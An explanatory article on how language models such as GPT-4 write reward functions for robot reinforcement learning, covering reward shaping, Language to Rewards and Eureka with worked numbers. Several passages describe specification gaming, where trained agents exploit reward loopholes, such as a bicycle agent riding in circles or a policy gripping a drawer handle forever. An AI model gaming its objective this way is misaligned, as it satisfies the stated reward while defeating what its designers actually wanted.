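# How language models write reward functions for reinforcement learning, and where this fails

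## What a reward function is and why it is hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Robotics laboratories use it to train machines to walk, grasp and fly. The reward comes from a reward function, which is code that gives the agent a number at each step. Somebody has to write that code before training can begin. Since 2023, researchers have been using language models, systems that produce text and code from a written request, to write reward functions.

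Take a robot hand that has to open a drawer. The *state* is everything that matters about the scene at one instant: the angles and speeds of the finger joints, the position of the handle, how far the drawer has slid out. An *action* is one set of commands to the motors. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, nowadays usually a neural network. A few hundred steps under one policy make up a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise its expected *discounted return*, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory with later rewards counting for less:

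G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100, so an agent rewarded only for opening the drawer does better by opening it soon.

Training takes many attempts, most of them clumsy, so engineers usually run it in a *simulator*, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. They very often use PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to learn a policy from rewards. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limits how much each update can change the policy. Model predictive control plans actions instead of learning a policy. At each step, it simulates many short futures, carries out the first action from the one with the highest total reward, and plans again. Researchers use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to judge videos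 of what a trained policy does.

The obvious reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This *sparse* reward states the goal well but is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves at random and almost never grips the handle and pulls, so its rewards are nearly all zero and don't distinguish promising movements from useless ones. A *dense* reward scores partial progress at every step. For the drawer, it might add the closeness of the fingertips to the handle and the distance the drawer has moved, then subtract a small penalty for wasted motor effort. Adding intermediate rewards like these is called *reward shaping*.

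Shaping a reward means deciding which quantities to include, in what mathematical form, and with what weights. Small differences in these choices matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated arm that had to press a button. Each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

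### The reward design problem

The engineer cares about the open drawer, and the dense reward is only a means to it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this distinction into a formal problem, and Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, restated a later version of it for rewards written as code. The problem has four ingredients. M is a model of the world: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which one state leads to the next. 𝓡 is a space of reward functions. A is a learning procedure, which takes a reward function R from that space and returns a policy trained in M. F is the *fitness function*, which takes a policy and returns a score, such as the share of attempts in which the drawer opens. The task is to find

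the R in 𝓡 that maximises F(A_M(R)).

The learning procedure uses R to train a policy, and F scores only that policy. A reward function can therefore be the best answer even if it looks nothing like the goal, and one that reads like a faithful description of the task is worthless if no policy can learn from it. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the designer can consult F only by submitting a policy, so they must train a policy under a reward to find out how good that reward is. These training runs account for most of the computation in any search for a good reward.

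Singh and colleagues demonstrated the gap between F and R with an agent on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for each time step when it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness itself, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each function for a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

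Rewarding the agent only for being fed, the natural choice, did very badly. The best reward function gave positive values for being fed, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst, even though the fitness function doesn't include it. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food also penalised thirst. Performance peaked when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04. When rewards favoured not being thirsty too strongly, agents kept their thirst quenched but ate little.

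In this original version, F scores the agent's behavior over its whole life, including its mistakes while learning, whereas Ma and colleagues score only the trained policy. In both versions, the best reward depends on the learner. The thirst penalty helps because the agent has limited time, and with unlimited time it would discover on its own that drinking leads to eating.

### Which bonuses are safe

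A shaped reward can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent ends up learning to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an added reward is harmless. They write the added term as F, a letter that the fitness function has already taken, so call it B, for bonus. For a move from state s to state s′,

B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

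where Φ, the *potential*, is any function that assigns a number to each state. One can think of it as a height: the agent gains reward for climbing and pays it back for descending.

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged is mostly bookkeeping. Add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

In the sum, +γΦ(s₁) cancels −γΦ(s₁), +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. If the potential counts as zero once the episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best or how the others rank.

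A bonus given at every step does not cancel out in this way. Suppose the drawer reward adds 0.1 for each step on which the hand grips the handle, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when the drawer opens. With γ = 0.99 and rewards counted from the moment of the grip, a policy that pulls the drawer open in 30 steps collects about 2.6 in grip bonuses and 0.75 for success, or about 3.35 in total. A policy that grips the handle of the closed drawer for 200 steps collects about 8.7, and the best policy under this reward never opens the drawer.

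The same idea can be written as a potential Φ, equal to 0.1 while the hand grips the handle and 0 otherwise. The reward is then 0.099 for taking hold, −0.001 for each further step of holding, and −0.1 for letting go. After discounting, the rewards over a cycle of gripping and releasing sum to exactly zero. This still encourages the agent to reach for the handle but removes the incentive to stall.

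Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change that lacks this form can make a worse policy optimal, except for rescaling the whole reward by a positive linear transformation. Most rewards that people and language models write in practice lack this form, though some come close. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) discuss one-time bonuses, such as 0.2 for picking up a key that opens a door on the way to a goal. If the state includes a flag for "already has the key", a one-time bonus behaves almost like a difference in potential, but it leaves out the discount correction and so isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues contrast this with bonuses given at every step, which can favour trajectories that delay the end of the task.

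The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, and real training runs stop well short of that. It also doesn't ensure that a given Φ will help. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) points to a later result by Eric Wiewiora that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different initial estimates of how valuable each state is. A good Φ is therefore a good first guess at those values, which someone still has to supply.

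A capable learner given a bonus of the wrong form often engages in *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective through behaviour that the objective's author did not want. In the classic example, from the 1990s, designers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a destination but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles and earn the reward again on every lap. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of this sort to rewards that did not derive from a potential.

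### How people write rewards

People who design reward functions mostly guess, train an agent, look at the result and guess again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this loop iterative reward design and mentions its nickname, "graduate student descent". The best-known evidence of how common it is comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed. Of these, 22 (92%) had used trial and error. The sample was narrow, drawn from two companies' AI research divisions and two American universities, but the paper also cites a review of autonomous driving research in which every publication surveyed reported the same method.

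Respondents to this survey were also asked whether they had observed suboptimal *behaviour* after training, and they could tick more than one answer. They ticked some version of "yes" 31 times and "no" 4 times. Ma and colleagues write that 89% of those polled said their rewards were sub-optimal, but the question was not about the rewards themselves, and the figure is probably a share of ticks rather than people, since 31 out of 35 is 89%. At most 20 of the 24 respondents (83%) can have said yes, and 11 of the 31 "yes" ticks were for cases where the respondent changed the learning algorithm or its settings rather than the reward. Seven people reported an agent that had exploited a loophole in the reward function. The survey still supports the claim that rewards often need repair.

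In a controlled study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a version of the food-and-water grid. All the participants had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth, and most were doctoral students. The sparse reward would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the best policy for the task.

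The usual cause was that participants ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, as 83% of them did. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1.0 for being both hungry and thirsty. The ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so its best plan is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step and never risking the walk to the food. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards accumulate.

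Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. One reward function reached a cumulative score of 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. The ranking of 5,196 reward functions under one discount factor or learning rate had almost no relation to their ranking under another. In terms of F(A_M(R)), the result depends on the algorithm A as well as the reward function R. A reward function is therefore good or bad only for a particular learner, and reading its code carefully can only partly show whether it is any good.

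### Automatic search before language models

Writing a reward can be treated as a search and automated. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, fixed the terms of a reward for robot navigation and let an optimiser choose the weights, scoring each trained agent on the true task objective. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to four simulated movement tasks. Each trial trained a new agent with one set of weights and scored it on a simple measure such as distance travelled. The optimiser then used the scores so far to pick the next weights. The search trained up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time. On the hardest task, making a humanoid travel as far as possible, searching over reward weights beat searching over the learning algorithm's settings by 489% with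 one of the two algorithms tested.

The choice of fitness function affected how the agents behaved. In a task where the humanoid had to stand up, neither of two fitness functions produced agents that quite did so. Agents selected by the benchmark's standard reward jumped and fell over in a loop, while those selected by the height they reached rose steadily to just above kneeling.

Other researchers had already searched without a template. Niekum evolved whole reward functions for the food-and-water grid using genetic programming, which randomly varies programs and keeps the ones that score best. The evolved rewards did slightly better than the best of Singh and colleagues' 3,240, and adding irrelevant variables slowed the search only a little. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggested that such searches would be most useful where environments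 vary or change, or where the agent has little time to learn. Ma and colleagues later described all of this early work as tuning parameters within given templates, which is accurate for the navigation and humanoid work but not for Niekum's programs, which had no template.

These methods did not use the task's meaning. Genetic programming starts from random programs, and nothing in it connects the word "drawer" with a handle, or a handle with the fingertips that have to reach it. It must find such connections by training and scoring agents, which takes little compute on a grid of 36 squares but a great deal for a robot hand.

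### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can supply that missing knowledge in different ways, which people often conflate under the name "reward design". In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Minae Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the model itself to score behaviour. The user describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples, the model reads a text description of what the agent did, and its judgement becomes the reward. This method suits negotiation games, where a bargaining style is easy to describe but hard to program. But it requires querying the model throughout training, and Ma and colleagues object that a number alone gives the designer nothing to inspect or revise.

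In Language to Rewards, a system from 2023, people write a template for the reward function, and the model fills in which quantities count, their targets and their weights. In Eureka, the model writes the reward function as free-form code and revises it based on training results. In both systems, the model finishes the reward function before each training run starts. The function is a short program that a person can read and that the simulator can run millions of times without calling the model again.

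## Letting the model fill in a reward template: Language to Rewards

Language models can describe how a dog would stand on its hind legs, but they are poor at choosing the motor commands that would make a robot dog do it. Those commands depend on the particular robot and rarely appear in the text that models learn from. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) used a reward function to get from descriptions to motor commands. They observed that people tend to ask a robot for outcomes, such as standing up, which are what a reward function scores.

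Language to Rewards prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 twice, first to turn the user's sentence into a detailed description of a movement, and again to turn that description into a reward. A planner then looks for motor commands that score well on that reward.

### From a sentence to a reward

Suppose the user of a four-legged robot types "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human". The first prompt, the *Motion Descriptor*, contains a form with blanks. Its main lines cover the torso's tilt and height, the direction the robot faces or how fast it turns, and the robot's destination or speed. Optional lines for each foot cover how high it lifts, how far it reaches, and its stepping rhythm. Each blank takes a number or a choice from a list. GPT-4 fills in the form and may not add lines.

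Twelve rules follow the form. Some only set the format, but one gives the height of the centre of the robot's torso, which is about 0.3 metres when the robot stands on all fours and about 0.65 metres when it stands upright. Another tells GPT-4 to assume "that the robot is capable of doing anything", presumably so that it doesn't simplify difficult requests. The prompt contains no worked examples of tasks.

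The second prompt, the *Reward Coder*, gives GPT-4 the completed form, a list of functions it may call, and one sample answer, which only shows the format. GPT-4 must not invent new functions, and it must guess a number when it is unsure of a value. It returns a few lines of code. For the two-legged stand, one call sets the torso's target height to 0.65 metres and its upward pitch to 90 degrees. Four more calls, one per foot, set the target height to 0.65 metres for the front feet and zero for the back feet.

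These calls fill in the parameters of a formula that stays the same for every task:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each term i concerns one quantity, such as the height of the torso. The parameter ψᵢ is the target for that quantity, and the *residual* rᵢ is the gap between the actual value and the target. The norm nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero. In the experiments, it squares the gap. The nonnegative weight wᵢ sets how much the term counts. Because of the minus sign, the reward is highest, at zero, when the robot meets every target.

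For a torso at height h, the residual is h − ψ. The table below works through the two-legged stand. GPT-4 chose the targets, the weights are the system's defaults, and the halfway pose is invented for illustration. For simplicity, foot heights are relative to the floor and all other terms are assumed to be zero.

| Term | Weight | Target | On all fours | Reward | Halfway up | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
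| Torso height | 1.0 | 0.65 m | 0.30 m | −0.12 | 0.45 m | −0.04 |
| Torso pitch | 0.6 | 90° | 0° | −1.48 | 45° | −0.37 |
| Two front feet | 2.0 each | 0.65 m | 0 m | −1.69 | 0.35 m | −0.36 |
| Total | | | | −3.29 | | −0.77 |

The pitch term uses radians, so a gap of 90 degrees is 1.57, and 0.6 × 1.57² is 1.48. The reward is dense because it rises from −3.29 to −0.77 and then to 0 as the robot gets up. Unlike the bonus for gripping the drawer handle, this reward doesn't encourage stalling, because a robot that stops halfway loses 0.77 at every step.

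Yu and colleagues write that the model sets both the targets and the weights, but the functions in their prompts have no argument for a weight. According to their appendix, the designers chose default weights that gave the reward terms about the same magnitude, and GPT-4 could change a weight only by setting it to zero, which switched the term off. The designers therefore still had to balance the terms, which is one of the harder parts of shaping a reward.

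### Planning instead of training

Language to Rewards passes the reward to MuJoCo MPC, open-source software that runs model predictive control in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The software replans constantly, so the robot can recover when something doesn't go as planned.

Yu and colleagues used two search methods, iLQG for the four-legged robot and Predictive Sampling for a robot hand. iLQG uses the slope and curvature of the reward to refine a plan, so it needs a smooth norm. It produces smooth, accurate movements. Predictive Sampling tries random variations of the current plan and keeps the best. It works better when the reward changes abruptly, such as when a finger touches or loses an object.

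The system therefore trains no policy, although Yu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could do the planner's job. The procedure A in the expression F(A_M(R)) from the reward design problem is now a planner. A user can see what a reward does almost at once, without waiting for a training run, but the simulator must keep running whenever the robot moves, with an up-to-date copy of the scene. Yu and colleagues also did this on a physical arm, after adding a term that discouraged jerky movements.

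### The test against Code as Policies

The main experiments used two simulated robots. One had four legs and 12 joints. The other was an arm with a human-like hand, with 27 degrees of freedom in total. Yu and colleagues wrote nine tasks for the first and eight for the second. The four-legged robot's tasks included sitting, rolling over, spinning, lifting a paw and standing on two feet. Some instructions were indirect. One mentioned the late afternoon and asked the robot to head for the sunset, and Yu and colleagues show the resulting code, which points the robot west. The hand had to touch, lift, move, flip and right objects, turn on a tap and open a drawer. Most of these tasks had numerical criteria for success. For example, an object that the robot was told to lift to 0.5 metres had to stay above 0.4 metres for a second.

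The main baseline was Code as Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes the robot's program directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program as Python code that queries perception functions, does geometric arithmetic and calls *control primitives*, which are ready-made movements. The four-legged robot had primitives for walking at a given speed, turning to face a direction and setting the joint angles of a leg. The hand had primitives for moving the palm to a position, opening the fingers and closing them.

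For each of 17 tasks, GPT-4 wrote 10 answers per method, and Yu and colleagues ran each answer 50 times. Language to Rewards reliably solved about 90% of the tasks, and Code as Policies solved about 50%. Language to Rewards did clearly better than the alternatives on 11 tasks and about as well on the others. Once GPT-4 had written a suitable reward, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks. It was less consistent on tasks that required dynamic or precise movement, such as standing on two feet or setting a banana upright.

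The sample answers help to explain the gap. For the two-legged stand, Code as Policies had to guess joint angles, and its three published answers contain three different sets. The three Language to Rewards answers all contain the same targets for the torso and feet. With a reward, GPT-4 only has to specify the final pose, and the planner computes the joint angles.

Code as Policies did well when a primitive already matched the task, as with touching an object, or when the prompt contained a close example, as with sitting down. Its score therefore depends on which primitives Yu and colleagues gave it. For example, the function that moved the hand took a position but no orientation, so there was no direct way to turn an object over. A richer set of primitives would probably have narrowed the gap, but building one takes expert work, and avoiding that work was one reason for using rewards.

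### What the Motion Descriptor adds

Yu and colleagues also tested the system without the Motion Descriptor, so GPT-4 wrote the reward code directly from the user's sentence. This version solved some tasks but failed on those that needed more reasoning. When the instruction was to open a drawer, the code often rewarded an open drawer but gave no reward for moving the hand to the handle.

The default weights show why that omission matters. Let q be how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1, and d the distance in metres from the palm to the handle. The full system's reward is

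R = −5d² − 10(q − 1)².

If the drawer is closed and the palm is, for example, 0.4 metres from the handle, the reward is −0.8 − 10 = −10.8. Moving the palm to the handle raises the reward to −10, so the planner can improve the reward before the drawer moves. Without the first term, the reward is −10 wherever the palm is until the drawer moves. As with a sparse reward, the planner must then find a pull by chance in one of the short futures it simulates.

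The form prevents this mistake by requiring a first line for the hand that states what the palm should move close to. GPT-4 still has to choose the handle from a list of objects and places, but a person has already decided that every task needs a target for the palm. This limits what the result can show about the model's own physical knowledge.

The mistakes were different in the two-legged stand. One answer written without the Motion Descriptor set the torso height to 0.6 metres and the pitch to zero, which means a level body at twice its normal height. Another had the right pitch but raised the front feet only 0.3 metres and set no target for the back feet.

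The system also did worse when Yu and colleagues removed all the prompts' rules except the one that fixed the output format. This was true whether they cut the rules from either prompt alone or from both, though cutting the Reward Coder's rules did more damage than cutting the Motion Descriptor's. (The paper uses other names for the two prompts in this comparison, but the rule numbers identify them.) Much of the system's reliability therefore comes from instructions that people wrote and refined for these two robots.

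### Correcting the reward in conversation

Because the robot responds almost immediately, a user can watch it and ask for changes. Yu and colleagues taught the four-legged robot to moonwalk this way, with four instructions.

The user first asked the robot to stand upright on two feet. The user then told it that it didn't need to keep its front paws at a certain height and could leave them to the controller. GPT-4 removed the two targets for the front feet and kept the rest. Finally, the user asked for a moonwalk. GPT-4 set the body moving backwards at 0.2 metres per second and had the back feet step alternately, once every two seconds. It also had the feet swing backwards, which produced an ordinary backward walk.

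In the fourth instruction, the user explained that in a moonwalk the robot goes backwards while its feet swing as if it were going forwards, and asked for a speed of 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 changed only the body's velocity, from −0.2 to −0.5, and the swing of each back foot, from −0.2 to 0.2. The user's explanation led GPT-4 to correct the sign of the swing parameter, which the user did not know existed.

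The form makes such corrections easier. Yu and Xia (2023) explain in *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, a post on Google's research blog, that users work with the description of the movement, which is easier to read than the reward function. They give this as a reason for using fixed terms. GPT-4 still had trouble writing a correct reward from scratch, and a user would have needed to understand the code to point out its mistakes.

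Conversation can also correct systems that use no reward. *Language Movement Primitives* (2026) uses a vision-language model to set the parameters of *dynamic movement primitives*, which are adjustable formulas for smooth trajectories. It reports 54% success without feedback on 31 real-robot tasks, against 35% for the best baseline. With up to three rounds of conversational correction, the gap grew from 19 to 30 percentage points.

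### What the template costs

A template works well when the robot is known and a user can describe the task as a pose, a position or a steady rhythm, especially if someone is there to watch and correct the result. The fixed terms make the model's answers more consistent, and the planner makes each attempt quick. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this stability reduces flexibility. Language to Rewards later did poorly as a baseline for Eureka, in which the model writes the whole reward.

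Someone has to write a separate template by hand for each type of body. The template for the hand also lists the objects in the scene by name, so a new object requires a new prompt. Some requests are hard to put into words. Yu and colleagues give the example of walking gracefully, and suggest that a user might show the system a video instead.

The template also lacks time-varying rewards. The foot-stepping term follows a repeating cycle, but the set of terms and their targets stay fixed until the user gives another instruction. In a second demonstration, the robot hand put an apple in a drawer, and the user divided the task into steps: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go and move away, and close the drawer. GPT-4 wrote a new reward for each step, while the user decided the order of the steps and when each was finished.

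Later work has measured how much the template limits performance. In *CoRAL*, Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026) kept a fast planner but let the language model write its own cost terms (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). Their system can divide a task into stages, each with its own cost function. It also estimates the mass and friction of objects and can revise the estimates and the costs while the robot works. They tested it in simulation against Language to Rewards and against costs written by a human expert. The table gives successes out of 10.

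| Task | Language to Rewards | CoRAL without revision | CoRAL | Expert, single cost | Expert, staged costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cutting board, then pick it up | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick and place among clutter | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Push with constant force | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

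Language to Rewards handled ordinary picking and placing well but struggled when success depended on controlling contact. The expert's results suggest two reasons. On the cutting board task, the expert failed every time with a single cost function but succeeded eight times with stages, so a fixed reward was probably unsuitable. For flipping a box, a single cost function from the expert was enough, with nine successes against four for Language to Rewards. The problem there was the objective the model produced, or how the planner found useful points of contact.

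Letting the model write new terms did not help by itself. Without revision, CoRAL succeeded in 25 of 60 trials, slightly fewer than the 29 for Language to Rewards, while the full CoRAL system succeeded in 50. The added freedom also led to new errors. The model sometimes weighted one term a thousand times as heavily as another, so the planner in effect ignored the smaller one. Cicek and colleagues then asked the model to justify its weights and keep them roughly between 0.1 and 10, which restored some of the constraint that Yu and colleagues had imposed through their defaults.

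The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) still describes handing a cost function to a solver as one of three ways to guide a robot's movement. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) objects to having a language model write that function because good prompt examples require technical expertise that users often lack, and because there is no principled way to detect the model's errors before the robot acts.

Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, dealt with the second problem by first trying each program in a simulated copy of the scene. They kept the fixed terms, and a vision-language model picks from a library of 12, such as the distance between two points or whether the gripper holds an object, and arranges them into stages. The robot must meet each stage's thresholds before moving to the next, so the objective can change during a task without a user's help.

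Their ablation is the best evidence that a template still helps with much stronger models than GPT-4. Using GPT-5.6 Sol on four tabletop tasks, the system succeeded in 20 of 40 first attempts with the library and 8 of 40 without it. When the model reviewed its own program before running it, the system succeeded in 26 attempts with the library and 14 without it. With the library, self-review and up to two rounds of feedback from failed simulations, success reached 90%. Language to Rewards reached 27.5% on the same tasks, but it has no self-review or feedback, so the closer comparison is with the new system's 50% on first attempts with the library and no self-review.

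Dividing tasks into stages introduced new errors. In one trial, the robot had to place a blackboard eraser on a box and release it, but the model had left the term for holding the eraser in the final stage, so the robot kept hold of it. After another failed simulation, the model removed the term and added a stage for the eraser to settle, and the next attempt worked. The controller also cannot return to a completed stage, for example if the robot drops an object after picking it up.

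## Letting the model write and revise reward code: Eureka

Ma and colleagues released Eureka in October 2023. In Eureka, GPT-4 reads part of the simulator's source code and writes the whole reward function in Python, without the hand-written templates used in Language to Rewards. Eureka then trains policies with that function, sends GPT-4 a summary of how the training went, and prompts it to write a better version.

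### What GPT-4 reads

The prompt describes the task in a sentence or a short paragraph, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". It also includes code, which a script extracts from the simulator's program for the task. The script keeps only the part that computes the robot's observations. For the humanoid, this part includes the variables for the torso's position, rotation and velocity, the joint angles, and the forces on the feet. The script leaves out the simulator's internals and the benchmark's own reward function, which would give away an answer. This also keeps the prompt short, which saved money and mattered more with the GPT-4 of 2023 than it would now.

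The rest of the prompt is nearly the same for every task and has no task-specific instructions. GPT-4 may use only variables that exist in the code, and it must return each component of the reward by name as well as the total. It also gets some general advice on writing a good reward, which is to squeeze components into a fixed range with an exponential and give each one a "temperature", a number that controls how sharply it rises or falls.

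### The search, step by step

One round of the search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently from the same prompt.
2. Eureka trains one policy with PPO under each candidate that runs without an error, and scores the policy with the fitness function F.
3. It picks the candidate with the highest score in this round.
4. It writes a *reward reflection* on that candidate. This is a text summary that lists the value of each reward component, and of the fitness function, at about ten points during training.
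5. It adds the candidate and the reflection to the prompt and asks GPT-4 for an improved reward. The next 16 candidates are therefore variations, or *mutations*, of this one.
6. If the round's winner beats the best reward so far, Eureka stores it.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the stored reward. Ma and colleagues ran the search from scratch five times per task, because a search that begins with poor drafts can get stuck.

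Having GPT-4 write 16 candidates at once protects the search against broken code. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. In practice, the first round produced at least one working reward on every task.

The prompt keeps only the latest round's winner and its reflection. That winner may be worse than an earlier one, so a bad round can set the search back, although it can't erase the stored reward. A good candidate can also lose by chance, because each gets only one training run. Ma and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that using a single run saves computation but makes the scores noisier. Only the final reward gets five new training runs, and the published result is their average.

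### What the search costs

One search takes up to 5 × 16 = 80 training runs, and five searches take up to 400. The paper's 29 tasks therefore take up to 11,600 runs, not counting candidates that crashed. Faust and colleagues had used up to 1,000 runs per task just to tune weights, so 400 is not excessive for writing a reward from scratch.

The search is practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors, which can make training up to a thousand times faster. Even so, each search took Ma and colleagues up to a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

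Later comparisons sometimes use the lower figure. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) has the language model write only a rough measure of progress on the task, and gives the agent a bonus for reaching levels of progress it has rarely visited. The paper counts four training runs per task for its method and 80 for Eureka, or 20 times as many. But it takes Eureka's scores from the original Eureka paper, where the main results are the best of the five searches, so the ratio is probably closer to 100.

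### An example reward and its three kinds of edit

Ma and colleagues illustrate the revisions with a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's draft had two components. The first rewarded the right rotation:

exp(−20 · |q·g − 1| / 2)

Here q and g are the object's current orientation and its target, each written as four numbers (a *quaternion*). The product q·g is 1 when they match, which makes the reward 1. The second component was the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. GPT-4 had added this distance to the reward, so the hand would have earned more reward by keeping its fingers away from the object.

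The edits are of three kinds:

- **Changing a number.** GPT-4 raised the temperature in the rotation component from 20 to 30. An object 30 degrees from its target then earned 0.60 instead of 0.71, and one 90 degrees away earned 0.01 instead of 0.05. The hand therefore had to get closer to the target to earn much.
- **Changing a formula.** GPT-4 replaced the distance d with exp(−10d), which is 1 at zero distance and shrinks as the fingertip moves away. This also fixed the sign.
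- **Adding a component.** GPT-4 subtracted a penalty based on how fast the object was spinning. It also gave the three components weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A template allows the first kind of edit, but only free-form code allows all three.

The new penalty does not do what GPT-4 intended. In a published search on the same task, GPT-4 explained it as a penalty for large angular velocities. Above a threshold ω₀, however, the penalty is exp(−k(ω − ω₀)), which is largest just past the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. With that search's values, ω₀ = 5 and k = 10, an object spinning at 5.1 radians per second loses 0.37 per step, and one spinning at 6 loses almost nothing. The rotation component is also flawed, because every orientation has two quaternions, q and −q, and the formula gives the full reward for one and practically none for the other.

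The policy still did well, turning the object to 10.43 targets in a row, up from 9.29 before GPT-4 added the penalty. Each version was trained only once, so the improvement may have been luck. Eureka selects rewards by how well the resulting policies perform, so it can select a reward even if the code or GPT-4's explanation of it is wrong.

### How a reflection leads to an edit

A fitness score shows how well a policy did but not which part of the reward was responsible. The reflection helps GPT-4 work this out, and the prompt includes three tips for reading it. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any component that barely changes during training, and rescale any component that is much larger than the others.

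In one search on the running humanoid, the reward was exp(v) + exp(h), where v is the forward speed and h is the height of the torso. The reflection showed the speed component climbing from 1 to 204 during training while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 then divided the speed by 5 inside the exponential, so a speed that had added 204 to the reward now added about 2.9. It also added a penalty for using energy, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. But GPT-4 divided the height by 10 as well, supposedly to balance the two components, and this made the height component vary even less.

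A flat component isn't always a problem. In the object-turning search, the rotation reward stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for most of training while successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. The hand gets a new target each time it succeeds, so its average distance from the target can stay the same even as it reaches more targets. GPT-4 sensibly kept this component, although the second tip suggested changing it.

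### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 tasks and 10 robots. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym, each with a different machine, such as a pole on a cart, a quadcopter, a four-legged robot or a humanoid. The other 20 come from the Dexterity benchmark, also called Bi-DexHands, in which a pair of five-fingered hands passes objects, opens doors or pours from a kettle. Both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised their rewards, although some of the tasks, such as balancing the pole, are much older.

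They compared Eureka with the *reference rewards* that the benchmarks' authors had written. Because fitness functions use different units, they converted each result to a *human-normalised score*:

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each term is the fitness of a trained policy. The "Eureka" policy is trained with Eureka's reward, the "Human" policy with the reference reward, and the "Sparse" policy directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 means Eureka matched the reference reward, and 0 means it did no better than training on the fitness function alone. If the "Sparse" policy succeeds 10% of the time and the "Human" policy 30%, a score of 1.52 means the "Eureka" policy succeeds about 40% of the time.

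The paper's headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%, or a score of 1.52. This score is a ratio of gains over the sparse policy, so it doesn't mean that Eureka's policies succeeded 52% more often. The ratio becomes very large when the reference reward barely improves on the sparse one. For example, one Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, to reduce the effect of such outliers.

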